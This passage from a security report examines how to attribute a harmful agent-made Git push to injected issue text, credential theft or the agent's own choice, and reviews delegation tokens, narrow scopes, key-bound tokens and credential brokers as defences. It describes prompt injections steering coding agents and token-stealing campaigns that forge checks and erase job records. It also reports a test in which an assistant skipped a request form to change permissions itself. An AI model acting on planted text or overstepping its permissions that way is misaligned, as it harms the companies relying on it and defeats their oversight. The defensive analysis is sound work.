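The value of a record depends on how likely it would be under each possible explanation. Let *I* mean that the issue text directed the change, and let *R* be a record that an investigator finds. Bayes' rule gives the odds of *I* after seeing the record:

P(*I* | *R*) / P(not *I* | *R*) = [P(*R* | *I*) / P(*R* | not *I*)] × [P(*I*) / P(not *I*)]

The last fraction is the odds before the investigator saw the record. The fraction before it, called the likelihood ratio, compares how likely the record is with and without an injection. If the record is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

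Suppose that one in every 1,000 commits like this comes from an injection. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The investigator learns that the push used the developer's valid token. This is equally likely with or without an injection, so the odds of an injection remain 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1%.

The investigator then finds a record that is 50 times more likely to appear if an injection occurred than if it didn't, such as an agent session in which the package name appears in the issue text but not in the developer's request. The odds of an injection rise to 50 to 999, a probability of 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. An injection is still unlikely because it was so rare to begin with. A second, independent record of the same strength would raise the probability to about 71%.

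The starting probability matters as much as the records do. If one in 20 such commits came from an injection, a single record with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the probability to about 72%. Nobody has published a starting probability for real pushes. The census of hidden text on GitHub can't provide one because it counted posts, not agent actions.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that both histories were equally likely to produce the record, not just that both could have. This is close to true of the account name, the token's hash and its scopes, because Git and GitHub handle them in the same way whatever the agent read. It may not be true of the changed lines. If attackers add downloads from outside websites more often than developers do, a reviewer is right to treat the new line in the build file as evidence of an injection. An attacker can weaken this evidence by asking for a change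 that developers often make.

The same rule explains the limits of clues about theft. An unfamiliar network address might be 100 times more likely if a thief made the push than under any of the other histories. Finding one would then raise the odds of theft against each of those histories by a factor of 100, but it would not change their odds relative to each other. An injection that was one-ninth as likely as an unprompted choice by the agent would still be one-ninth as likely afterwards.

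### An agent that acted without a request or an attacker

The possibility that an agent chose an action itself is easy to overlook because most published incidents involve an attacker. Vuppala describes a case without one in a November 2026 account for Biometric Update. His team was testing a company assistant that could file data access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had told it to, and Vuppala describes it as an eager assistant trying to solve the problem.

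He then explains that if a company let an assistant like this use a shared administrator account, a change it made at an employee's request would look legitimate because it came from an administrator's account. The log would contain the name of that account but not the employee's request, so nobody could later find out who had wanted the change or whether anyone had approved it.

This is an account of a test by one person, who did not publish logs or name the model, and the assistant was not a coding agent. It can't establish how often agents do such things, but it shows that an unauthorised action with a valid credential need not involve an attacker. An investigator who has ruled out theft therefore shouldn't assume that someone planted text.

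The case also shows that "unprompted" is a matter of degree. The tester didn't ask the agent to change the permissions, but the remark about the deadline probably influenced it. In the invented example, suppose the issue contained the sentence "this worked when we had the old package". A reader might take that as background or as an instruction to restore the package. Even with a complete copy of the session, the investigator could find it hard to decide whether the agent restored the package because of the issue text or by its own choice.

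A company can block an action without knowing who or what prompted it. Vuppala recommends that the application refuse an agent's attempt to change permissions, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning led to it. This works well for actions an agent never needs to take. It is harder to apply to the build file, because coding agents routinely edit build files and the developer may have wanted this change.

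### Accounts, causes and legal responsibility

One could object that identity providers were only meant to confirm that someone signed in, not to explain that person's actions. Before coding agents existed, a developer might have copied a harmful line from an online forum into a build file, and the provider wouldn't have recorded that either.

The objection is right about what providers do. They also couldn't identify who gave the instruction, because they don't receive the issue or the agent's session. Even if a company sent every request through its provider, the provider would have a full list of the agent's actions but not the text that led to them.

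In the past, companies could manage with these records because they could also ask the developer. If she had copied a line of code from a forum, she would probably remember it, or at least recognise the change. When an agent has made the change, she may not know why it is there. The provider keeps the same records as before, but they are now less useful to an investigator.

People disagree partly because they use "attribution" to mean different things. Account attribution identifies the account that performed an action. Causal attribution identifies what led to the action. Legal responsibility concerns who must answer for the result under the law or a contract.

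In the example, GitHub's records are good evidence that the developer's account made the push. Account attribution gives that answer no matter who was using the account, even if it was a thief.

Causal attribution gives a different answer for each history. One way to test a possible cause is to remove it and see whether the result changes. If the agent would not have added the package without a particular sentence in the issue, that sentence was a cause. The researchers who replayed attacks from GitHub used this method, running each item with and without its hidden text. An action can have several causes. The sentence in the issue had an effect only because the developer asked the agent to fix that issue and let it push without her approval.

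Neither of these automatically establishes legal responsibility. If the package harms customers, the company may be liable to them in all four histories because it released the software. The cause may still matter when the company decides whether to discipline the developer or pursue the person who wrote the issue. It would be a mistake to blame the developer simply because her account name is in the log, or to assume that nobody is responsible because the agent made the choice.

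Identity systems could reasonably do more to show whether a person or an agent is using an account. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, originally planned to extend its existing risk framework to AI agents, but its working group found the problems different enough to need a separate framework, Biometric Update reports. The group's chair, John Fiske, said one of the biggest risks is agents that misrepresent themselves as human users.

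The SC Media commentary proposes that companies should be able to look up which agent acted for which user, on which resource, and who authorised it. For the commit in the example, that lookup could help rule out the thief. If the agent made the push, the lookup would show that the developer's agent changed the booking software on her behalf and with her authorisation. It would show the same thing whether the idea for the package came from her, the issue or the agent.

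## Separate identities for agents and tokens that record delegation

If a coding agent had its own identity, a company could tell the agent's pushes from the developer's. A delegation token would identify both the user and the agent acting for that user in every request to the code host. But it would not show whether the agent was following the developer's instructions, a planted instruction or its own plan.

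### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's rights. With impersonation, the agent receives the developer's rights within certain limits, and the service can't distinguish the agent from the developer. With delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the service can identify it as the developer's representative.

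An agent that uses the token stored on a developer's laptop impersonates her, even if nobody chose that arrangement. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that this undermines non-repudiation, because the agent may do things the developer did not understand or agree to. It recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the person or system that operates them.

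The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in, had made a similar recommendation in its October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. In it, South argues that agents should prove what a user has delegated to them while remaining distinguishable from that user. South also warns against each vendor inventing its own identity system for agents, because developers would have to connect to every system separately and each would have its own weaknesses.

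In another 2025 paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and other researchers proposed three linked credentials. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and a delegation token connects them. They also proposed translating a user's plain-language limits into structured permissions that ordinary software can enforce, so that enforcement does not depend on how a model interprets a sentence.

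Recording delegation in a token makes the agent easier to find in the log, but doesn't by itself make the token safer. An impersonation token that works once, on one repository, would limit the damage from a planted instruction better than a delegation token that covers everything the developer can reach.

### How a token exchange works

Suppose a company's code host accepts delegation tokens from the company's authorisation server. Under RFC 8693, the agent would get and use one as follows:

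1. The agent's software obtains a token that identifies the developer (the subject token) and another that identifies the agent (the actor token).
2. It sends both to the authorisation server and asks for a new token. It can specify the service where it will use the new token and the scope it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The developer's token may include a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party allowed to act for her, and the server can check the agent against it.
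4. If the policy allows the delegation, the server issues a token that contains both identities.
5. The agent's software sends this token to the code host with its request.

The decoded token might look like this. The names are made up, but the format follows the standard.

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" },
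  "scope": "repo:write",
  "exp": 1794312000
}
```

Each field is a claim. The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The developer is the subject ("sub") and the agent is the actor ("act"). The last number is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon UTC on 10 November 2026. An impersonation token could be identical but without the "act" claim.

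If the software sends only the developer's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, not one that records delegation. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee delegation either, because Jones and colleagues let the server decide whether to include the actor in the new token. They also let each deployment decide whether the server authenticates the software making the request. Without that check, anyone who stole a token could exchange it for others.

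The exchange doesn't cancel the original token. If the agent can read the developer's token from a file on her laptop, it can send that token to the code host, and the push will look like hers. An attacker could plant text instructing the agent to do this. The actor claim is therefore reliable evidence only if the company also keeps the developer's credentials out of the agent's reach.

### What the code host has to check and log

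The actor claim has an effect only if the code host uses it. The host first has to check the token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry and scope, as with any token in this format. It then has to determine what this agent may do for this developer. It might let the agent push to a branch but not add people to the repository, even though the developer could add them herself.

The host needs to log the subject and the actor in separate fields, along with the operation, the resource and the time. A system that records one user per event might keep only the subject, and the agent's push would then look like the developer's again. The host should also record who issued the actor's identity. Jones and colleagues note that a name may be unique only in combination with its issuer, so two identity providers could use "coding-agent-17" for different agents.

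How useful the log is also depends on what counts as one agent. If every copy of a product has the same actor name, an investigator can tell which product made a push but not which session to examine. Giving each session its own identity would solve this, but the company would have to create and retire many identities. Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or should change with the task.

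The host also needs a rule for tokens without an actor claim. It can treat such a token as evidence that the developer acted personally only if agents can't obtain one. As long as some agents in the company still use developers' own tokens, a missing claim is very weak evidence that the developer acted personally.

GitHub's audit fields for its Copilot agents already give a company similar information by identifying the agent's session and the person who started it. GitHub can fill them in reliably because it runs those agents. When an agent runs on a laptop, GitHub sees only the developer's token and whatever the commit contains, such as an optional co-author label. An actor claim, by contrast, comes from the authorisation server, whose signature lets the host detect changes to the claim.

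### Agents that pass work to other agents

A coding agent might ask a separate testing agent to run the tests, and the testing agent might then need a file from the code host. Under RFC 8693, the testing agent can exchange the token it received for a new one. The developer is still the subject of the new token. Its actor claim lists the testing agent as the current actor, with the coding agent nested inside as an earlier actor.

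Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as information only, so the service must base its decision on the token's main claims and the current actor. A code host that follows the standard can therefore log that a request passed through an untrusted agent, but it can't refuse the request for that reason. The nested list of actors can also be confusing, because an agent that exchanges its token twice, perhaps to narrow the scope, may be listed twice, as though two agents had been involved.

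Two proposals from 2026 try to improve these records. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token or to classify actors by kind. This gap matters to anyone looking for AI agents in a log, because the actor in RFC 8693 can also be a person, as in the RFC's example of an administrator acting for a user.

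RFC 8693 allows a nested list of actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating it from one exchange to the next. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain of actors they disclose and whether a recipient can verify it. A full chain helps an investigator but may reveal a company's internal systems to an outside service.

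Both documents are individual proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. The first version of McGuinness's draft expired on 1 November 2026. The OAuth working group's name at the top of the draft doesn't mean the group has adopted it. Adopted drafts have names beginning with "draft-ietf", while individual proposals usually have the author's name or initials in place of "ietf".

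### Describing the permitted action in detail

A single OAuth scope, such as "repo", can be very broad. NIST explains that concern about such coarse scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396, 2023), which let software ask for more specific permissions. The software adds a field called "authorization_details" to its request. For a coding agent, it might contain this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
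  "type": "repository_change",
  "locations": ["https://code.example.com/booking"],
  "actions": ["read", "open_pull_request"]
}]
```

The authorisation server can show these details to the developer or compare them with the company's policy. If the server approves them, the code host must enforce them. With the permissions above, the agent could propose a change but not merge it.

The standard supplies the structure and some common fields, but each service must define its own permission types. "Repository_change" is an invented type that would work only if the code host and the authorisation server both implemented it. Each new type therefore means more work for the service, whereas every OAuth system already supports simple scopes.

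Better token formats can't fully solve the problem of choosing a coding agent's permissions in advance, because the developer may not know which files need to change until the agent has read the code. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can limit an agent to the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. If the permission is too narrow, the agent has to keep asking for more, but if it is broad enough for any likely fix, it will probably also allow some harmful changes.

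### Approving the connection through the company

Cross-App Access, formally the Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, lets a company's identity provider decide whether an agent may connect to an application. The provider approves the connection by issuing an intermediate token, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.

The identity provider, the agent's software and the application all have to support Cross-App Access. According to SC Media, most business applications already run their own OAuth servers, so they can add a new type of request without building a separate system. Cross-App Access is also an official authorisation extension to MCP, which gives makers of agent tools a common way to adopt it. It has attracted more support than the actor proposals, but it is still a working-group draft.

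The design issues tokens without involving the user. An agent can start with a short-lived, read-only token and request wider access later without interrupting anyone. SC Media presents this as an improvement, because most organisations grant broad access at the start to avoid the disruption of re-authorising an agent for each new scope. But an agent following planted text could also request wider access without the developer noticing, and the identity provider would approve the request if the administrator's policy allowed it.

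The intermediate token identifies the user and the client, which is the application requesting access, but this may not be enough to identify an agent. If the client is a code editor, the developer and the agent inside it may use the same connection. An administrator could then see that the editor had access to the code host, but not whether a person or a model made a particular request.

The table compares the specifications discussed so far with Transaction Tokens, a related draft that NIST describes as a way to carry authorisation details through a chain of people and agents.

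| Specification | What it adds | Who has to support it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | The actor's identity next to the user's | Authorisation server, agent software, receiving service | Published standard, 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Structured details of permitted actions | Authorisation server, agent software, receiving service | Published standard, 2023 |
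| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | Company approval of a connection | Identity provider, agent software, application | Working-group draft |
| Transaction Tokens | Authorisation details that follow a request between services | Services along the chain | Working-group draft |
| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | A consistent description of actors across token types | Authorisation servers, receiving services | Individual proposal |
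| Verifiable Actor Chains | Rules for preserving and checking a list of actors | Authorisation servers, every service in the chain | Individual proposal |

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST may influence which of these specifications companies adopt. In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, with software development as one suggested use. They listed linking users to agents and tracking the origin of prompts and other inputs as separate areas of work. That division is sensible because even a perfect record of who delegated to whom would not include the text the agent had read.

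Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. The centre has since published a summary of the responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that more respondents wanted standards to develop gradually than to change radically.

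Beaudet and Rufrano, who set out the recommendations of the Digital Chamber, a trade association, belong to that larger group and argue for extending established standards such as OAuth instead of creating separate ones for AI. The company Hushmesh takes a version of the opposing view in a comment under NIST's August post. It argues that existing systems can authenticate an agent, but that anyone who relies on the agent also has to trust the operators, infrastructure and key management behind it, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several companies work together. Hushmesh wants a new design that would let others verify these dependencies, and it is developing one itself.

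The gradual approach seems more practical for a company identifying its own coding agents, because the company already controls its identity provider and can choose which agents to approve. Hushmesh's objection is stronger when an agent belongs to another organisation, because the company then has to trust that organisation's account of what the agent is and who runs it.

In October 2026, NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. To prevent the confused deputy problem, the principles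 combine delegation with least privilege, a separate policy system and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

The project has not yet produced a finished design that companies can copy. NIST plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples. One demonstration will cover software development, according to *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop commentary that describes the centre's September outline.

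### Registering agents or checking each request

Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) starts with a register of agents and argues that each one needs an owner, a stated purpose, limited access and a planned end date. Temporary agents should expire automatically, and owners of long-running agents should regularly have to justify the agents' access. Without a register, a security team may not know which agents it has or whom to ask about them.

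Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, gives agents their own type of identity, separate from the accounts of employees and ordinary applications. A company creates an agent's identity from a template called a blueprint and assigns a sponsor, a person accountable for the agent. An administrator can then disable one agent without closing an employee's account.

Coding agents on laptops are harder to register. A developer can install one in a few minutes, and it works immediately with her existing credentials. NIST notes that local agents make it difficult to keep a central list. A register may therefore be less complete for the local agents that impersonate developers than for hosted agents, which the company has to approve anyway.

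Others object that knowing an agent's identity doesn't justify a particular action. In a comment on the same post, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argues that a system should confirm an agent's authority for each consequential action beforehand, and block the action if it can't. Another commenter points out that an agent can change tools, find new data or delegate to another agent after it receives approval. Every identity and permission in the chain could be valid even if the agent has moved away from the original task.

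These approaches are partly complementary. An application can apply stricter rules to agents only if it can recognise them, so checks on each request work better when agents have separate identities. A register without such checks gives investigators a name but does not stop a harmful push. The main disagreement is over whether a company can rely on identity and general permissions once it has set them up, or whether each important action needs its own decision.

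In principle, there is a strong case for deciding on each of a coding agent's actions individually, because a harmful change can fall well within the agent's normal permissions. But it is hard to find someone or something able to make these decisions. A fixed rule can't tell a wanted package from an unwanted one. A second model could read the change and the conversation, but planted text might mislead it too. A person who has to approve everything soon stops reading. NIST warns of this and compares it to attackers sending sign-in prompts until a tired user accepts one.

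NIST mentions one compromise, a "flight plan", which is a set of actions that the user approves in advance. The agent would need to ask again only if it departed from the plan. This would work best for predictable jobs. A plan to "fix the failing tests" could cover almost any edit, and a plan that listed every file would often be out of date once the agent found the cause of the failures.

SpruceID, which develops digital identity software, suggested in its comments to NIST that an agent start with specific capabilities and make a separate request when it needs more. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy and has the same weakness, since a harmful edit within the agent's existing capabilities won't trigger a request.

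### What the two names leave out

The table shows what a code host would find in the token for the histories from the previous section and for a push by the developer herself. This assumes that the host supports delegation tokens and that the agent uses one.

| What happened | Subject in the token | Actor in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pushed the change herself | Developer | None |
| Agent pushed what she requested | Developer | Agent |
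| Agent followed planted text | Developer | Agent |
| Agent chose the change unprompted | Developer | Agent |
| Thief used the developer's own token | Developer | None |
| Thief used a copied delegation token | Developer | Agent |

With a token that records delegation, the developer can show that her agent made a push, and the company can check the agent's session instead of asking her to remember typing the change. If that session contains no matching push, a copied token becomes a more likely explanation.

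But the token is the same in all three cases where the agent made the push, partly because of timing. The agent may receive its token before it opens the issue that contains the planted text, in which case the token can't reflect anything in that issue. Requesting a new token for each action wouldn't solve this, because the agent's software would send the same two identities and could request the same scope, whatever had prompted the model.

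A company might need to distinguish these cases even to classify an incident. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published guidance on incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), as a September executive order requires of federal agencies. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" involves significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so prompt injection isn't the primary cause of such an incident. The same harmful push could fall inside or outside the definition depending on whether anyone instructed it, and the subject and actor claims would not show which.

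Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A field for the agent's purpose would give an investigator something to compare with the developer's request. But if the model wrote the description, it wouldn't be independent evidence of what the developer wanted, because planted text could influence it as well as the push. A misled agent might honestly describe an added package as necessary for the tests because it had read that in the issue.

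Approval from outside the agent would be stronger evidence. The identity company iProov has released open-source software called HAPS (Human Approval and Presence Specification). Biometric Update reports that it uses proof an agent can't supply, such as a live scan of the user's face, to show that a person approved a specific action. Dominic Forrest, iProov's chief technology officer, argues that a passkey or password alone doesn't show whether a person or an agent authorised something. iProov sells face verification, but his argument is sound for any credential an agent can use.

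If the approval covered the exact change, it would help distinguish a push the developer accepted from one she never saw. It still wouldn't show who first suggested the change, since the agent could present an attacker's idea as its own fix and the developer could approve it in good faith.

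## Narrower credentials and keeping secrets away from the agent

A company that can't tell who prompted a push can still limit what a push can do by giving the agent a token that covers fewer repositories, permits fewer operations or expires sooner. It can also keep the token out of the agent's environment. These controls work well against disclosure, where someone copies a token and uses it elsewhere, but do much less when an agent misuses access it needs for its job.

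### The reach of a stolen token

An ordinary developer token can give access to many repositories, including some the developer doesn't own. Starting on 10 November 2026, someone used stolen credentials for 4,837 GitHub accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, or about 13 per account. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) attributes the count to the security company Aikido. In 10,431 cases, the account had access only as a collaborator or through an organisation.

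From the test, the attacker learned whether the account could write to the repository. In at least 1,806 public repositories, the attacker then pushed a script that ran inside the project's automated jobs and copied their secrets. In most of the others, either the attacker pushed nothing more, or the repository's settings or the account's permissions stopped the script.

Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*, the script also used the cloud credentials it found. In AWS, Amazon's cloud service, it created long-lived access keys and changed a role (a set of permissions a program can take on) so that any AWS account could use it. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, it added a sign-in method that works for jobs in the compromised repository. The role and the Azure sign-in keep working after the owner has replaced every stolen token, so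 the owner has to find and undo those changes in each cloud account.

The campaign is relevant to coding agents because they often hold the same kinds of token, but none of this is evidence that agents leaked the tokens the attacker got. Aikido's analysis doesn't explain how the attacker got them. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports that StepSecurity traced some to hosting company Fly.io's GitHub app, which could act as any user who had connected a GitHub account. Fly.io reset all its GitHub connections on 12 November, but its status notice, *GitHub connections reset* (2026), gives no cause.

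### Limits by repository and operation

GitHub offers three main kinds of token that a developer might give to an agent. The classic personal token is the broadest.

| | Classic personal token | Fine-grained personal token | App installation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All that the user can write to, with the "repo" scope | Chosen repositories of one user or organisation | Those where the app is installed, or a shorter list of up to 500 |
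| Operations | Broad scopes | Individual permissions | The app's permissions, or fewer |
| Lifetime | Long-lived | Up to one year, or no expiry | One hour |
| Acts as | The user | The user | The app |

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens over classic ones wherever possible. An organisation's owners can require approval for each fine-grained token that reaches its resources, and they can restrict classic tokens. Both kinds are tied to the user who made them, so a fine-grained token limits what an agent can do, but the agent's pushes still appear under the developer's name. An installation token limits the agent's access and also gives it a separate name.

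According to GitHub, an installation token gets all of the app's permissions unless the software requesting it lists the ones it wants. The software can't request permissions the app doesn't have.

Limiting the agent to one repository would have stopped the leak from the GitHub MCP server. Broad read access also caused the GitLost leak, so read permissions need the same care as write permissions.

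Limits by operation are harder to get right, because a permitted operation can have the same effect as a forbidden one. Suppose a company lets its agent push code but not edit workflow files. In the wfx-loot campaign, the attacker usually edited an existing workflow file, which this limit would block. But in the repository nextcloud/docker, the attacker added the malicious code to an ordinary script that the project's workflow already ran. SafeDep, which sells tools for checking software dependencies, found another 771 repositories where the malicious code was set to run whenever someone installed the project's packages. An agent allowed to edit ordinary files could make either change.

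A narrow token also achieves little if the agent can access a broad one. An agent on a laptop might receive a fine-grained token for the booking software while the developer's classic token remains in the credential store. If planted text leads the agent to use the classic token, the fine-grained token's limits don't apply.

### Short lifetimes

Replacing stolen tokens by hand requires a complete list of them, and companies make mistakes. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, detected an attack on 11 May 2026 and quickly replaced many of the tokens in its GitHub workflows. It missed one, and the attackers used it to get into the company's repositories and steal code, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026). Cline had made a similar mistake three months earlier, when it deleted the wrong npm token.

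A token that expires by itself doesn't have to be on anyone's list. However, expiry helps only if it comes before the thief has finished, and thieves automate their work. The security company Wiz found a tool that takes a stolen GitHub token, finds every repository the token can open and adds a job to each one that prints its secrets. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that the tool downloads the secrets and deletes the record of the job seconds later, so a token that lasts an hour gives it plenty of time.

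A one-hour token is useless to someone who finds it the next day, so short lifetimes are a good defence against the accidental leaks described earlier, where a token ends up in a settings file that a developer later publishes. The stored key used to obtain the tokens needs protection too. A GitHub app's software requests each installation token with a private key that doesn't expire, so a company that leaves this key on the agent's machine gains very little from short-lived tokens.

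### An exposure calculation

One way to compare credentials is to multiply the number of repositories a token covers by the number of days it works:

exposure = repositories × days

A token for 40 repositories that lasts 90 days has an exposure of 40 × 90 = 3,600 repository-days. A token for one repository that lasts an hour has an exposure of 1/24 of a repository-day, which is 86,400 times less. Covering fewer repositories reduces exposure by a factor of 40, and the shorter lifetime reduces it by a factor of 2,160.

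The second factor largely disappears if the agent's software keeps renewing the token. Suppose it gets a new one-hour token for the same repository whenever the old one expires, for 90 days. A thief who copies one of these tokens still gets at most 1/24 of a repository-day of access, but the agent gets 90 repository-days, only 40 times less than with the original token. Almost all of the protection against a misled agent therefore comes from the repository limit.

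Repository-days measure the opportunity for attack, not the harm. They would be proportional to the expected number of attacks only if every repository were equally at risk in every hour. That isn't true for an agent that handles bug reports, because it has the token while it reads the planted text. Repositories also differ in how much harm a push can do. Forty repositories of old experiments may matter less than the one from which a company releases its product.

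Defang (2026), a company whose tools deploy software to the cloud, described an attack through a GitHub app that had very little access. The company used the app for development and testing and had installed it on only two of its own repositories. On 12 November 2026 an attacker acting as the app pushed a commit to one of them and tagged it as a release. Defang's production environment trusted release tags, so the attacker's code ran in an automated job with access to the production credentials. The attacker copied these and downloaded the company's main database.

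Defang says that the app had more permissions than it needed, including permission to change deployment environments. But with two repositories, its exposure was low by the formula above. The visible activity lasted about four and a half hours, and only one push mattered. A company choosing an agent's permissions therefore also has to consider what a push triggers automatically, as was already clear from Cline's shared cache.

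### Tokens bound to a key

A bearer token works for anyone who copies it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), defined in the 2023 standard RFC 9449, changes this by tying a token to a cryptographic key:

1. The agent's software creates a key pair. When it requests a token, it sends the public key with a message signed by the private key.
2. The authorisation server issues a token tied to a fingerprint of the public key.
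3. For each request, the software sends the token with a new signed message, called a proof. The proof contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The receiving service checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint and rejects the request if anything doesn't match.

If an agent posts such a token in a public comment, a reader can't use it without the private key. The proof is also of little use on its own, because it covers only one type of request to one address and soon expires.

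DPoP doesn't prevent misuse by the agent itself. When a misled agent requests a push, the software signs the proof as usual. The proof doesn't cover the content of the request, so it is equally valid for a good commit and a harmful one. If the private key is in a file the agent can read, planted text can make the agent disclose both the key and the token. A hardware chip can keep the key from being copied, but the agent may still be able to use the chip to sign proofs.

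DPoP works only if both the authorisation server and the receiving service support it, so a company can't add it on its own to a code host that someone else runs. Under GitHub's instructions, software sends installation tokens as bearer tokens. For Git, SSH keys already provide similar protection against copying, with the same weakness when an agent can use the key.

### Protected branches

A branch is a separate line of changes within a repository, and most projects release their software from one main branch. A code host can protect that branch by accepting changes only through a pull request that has passed certain tests or been approved by another person. An agent can then push its fix to a side branch and propose it in a pull request, and the main branch stays the same until someone merges the fix.

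This is the first control here that deals with harmful content. In the earlier booking software example, a reviewer might have noticed the extra package before it reached customers. But the protection depends on the reviewer and on the agent being unable to approve its own work. If the agent opens a pull request under an app's name but can also use the developer's token, it may be able to approve the request as her.

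Automated tests can also fail as a safeguard if an attacker forges their results. A code host usually receives test results as status messages, and the wfx-loot script forged passing messages to get past branch protection. GitHub lets a repository's owner accept a required status only from a chosen app, which helps if the attacker can't act as that app.

Some damage doesn't involve the main branch. The tool that Wiz found and calls Gheist pushed its jobs to new side branches, and on GitHub such a push can start a job immediately. In Defang's case, the release depended on a tag, which is a label on a commit and needs its own protection. For both reasons, a company that lets an agent push to side branches should keep valuable secrets away from jobs that run there.

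Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has also held suspicious job runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Every public Gheist run that Wiz examined was still on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. The hold doesn't cover private repositories, where Wiz saw jobs finish. It also didn't stop wfx-loot from running in at least 1,806 public repositories about three and a half months later, possibly because wfx-loot mostly changed existing workflows, whereas Gheist added new ones.

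### A credential broker for a Git push

All of the controls so far leave a credential where the agent can use it, and often where it can read it. A credential broker is a component outside the agent that holds the secret and makes permitted requests on the agent's behalf. Suppose the developer at the booking company asks an agent to fix the failing tests, and the agent works in a sandbox that can reach GitHub only through a broker. A push would go as follows:

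1. When the session starts, the company's software tells the broker that this session may push to one side branch of the booking repository. The sandbox receives a temporary session credential that works only at the broker.
2. The agent runs an ordinary push. Git sends the new commits to the broker with the session credential.
3. The broker checks that the credential is valid and that the push is for the right repository and branch. It also checks the operation, so it can accept new commits but refuse to delete the branch or rewrite its history.
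4. If everything matches, the broker replaces the session credential with the real GitHub token and forwards the push.
5. GitHub checks the token and replies. The broker passes the reply back without the token.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes a design of this kind for the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers. A proxy handles all communication between Git and GitHub. Git inside the sandbox signs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy verifies the credential, checks the contents of the request (for example, that the push is only to the configured branch), and then attaches the real token. Keys for signing commits are also kept outside the sandbox.

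An agent can't print or commit a token that isn't in its environment, so a broker protects a token much better than an instruction not to reveal it. A broker would have blocked the credential theft in Comment and Control when the agent displayed its environment variables, as long as it covered every secret in the job. If the session credential leaks, a thief still has to reach the broker to use it, and can use it only for the permitted branch while the session lasts.

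The broker can't verify that the developer wanted the change. In the example, it would check the repository, the branch and the operation, find all three correct and forward the commit with the extra package. The broker is then a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, although its fixed rules confine the damage to one branch.

A broker also puts many credentials in one place, so someone who breaks into it might be able to act for every developer whose tokens it holds. The Fly.io tokens in the wfx-loot campaign illustrate this risk because one company's app had access to many users' GitHub accounts, though they don't prove that anyone broke into Fly.io.

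#### Brokers on a developer's machine

The same idea works for other services and on a laptop. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* suggests having a proxy outside the agent's environment add an API key to each request. In Docker's agent sandboxes, the agent's environment contains only a placeholder for the secret, and a proxy on the host machine supplies the real value. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the proxy can fetch the secret from a password manager when needed, so Docker's own store holds only a reference to it.

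These tools protect only the secrets that a developer gives them to manage. The agent has to be able to read the project, so the developer would have to move a password out of the project's .env file before the tools could protect it.

A sandbox without a broker gives weaker protection. As Anthropic described its local sandbox in 2025, by default it let commands read and write in the project folder and blocked changes to files elsewhere. Blocking changes doesn't prevent reading, so a key in the home directory could still end up in the model's context unless the developer blocked that path too. The sandbox relied on its network limits to stop a key from leaving, but those limits have to allow GitHub if the agent works with it, which leaves the same way out as in the attack on the Copilot agent.

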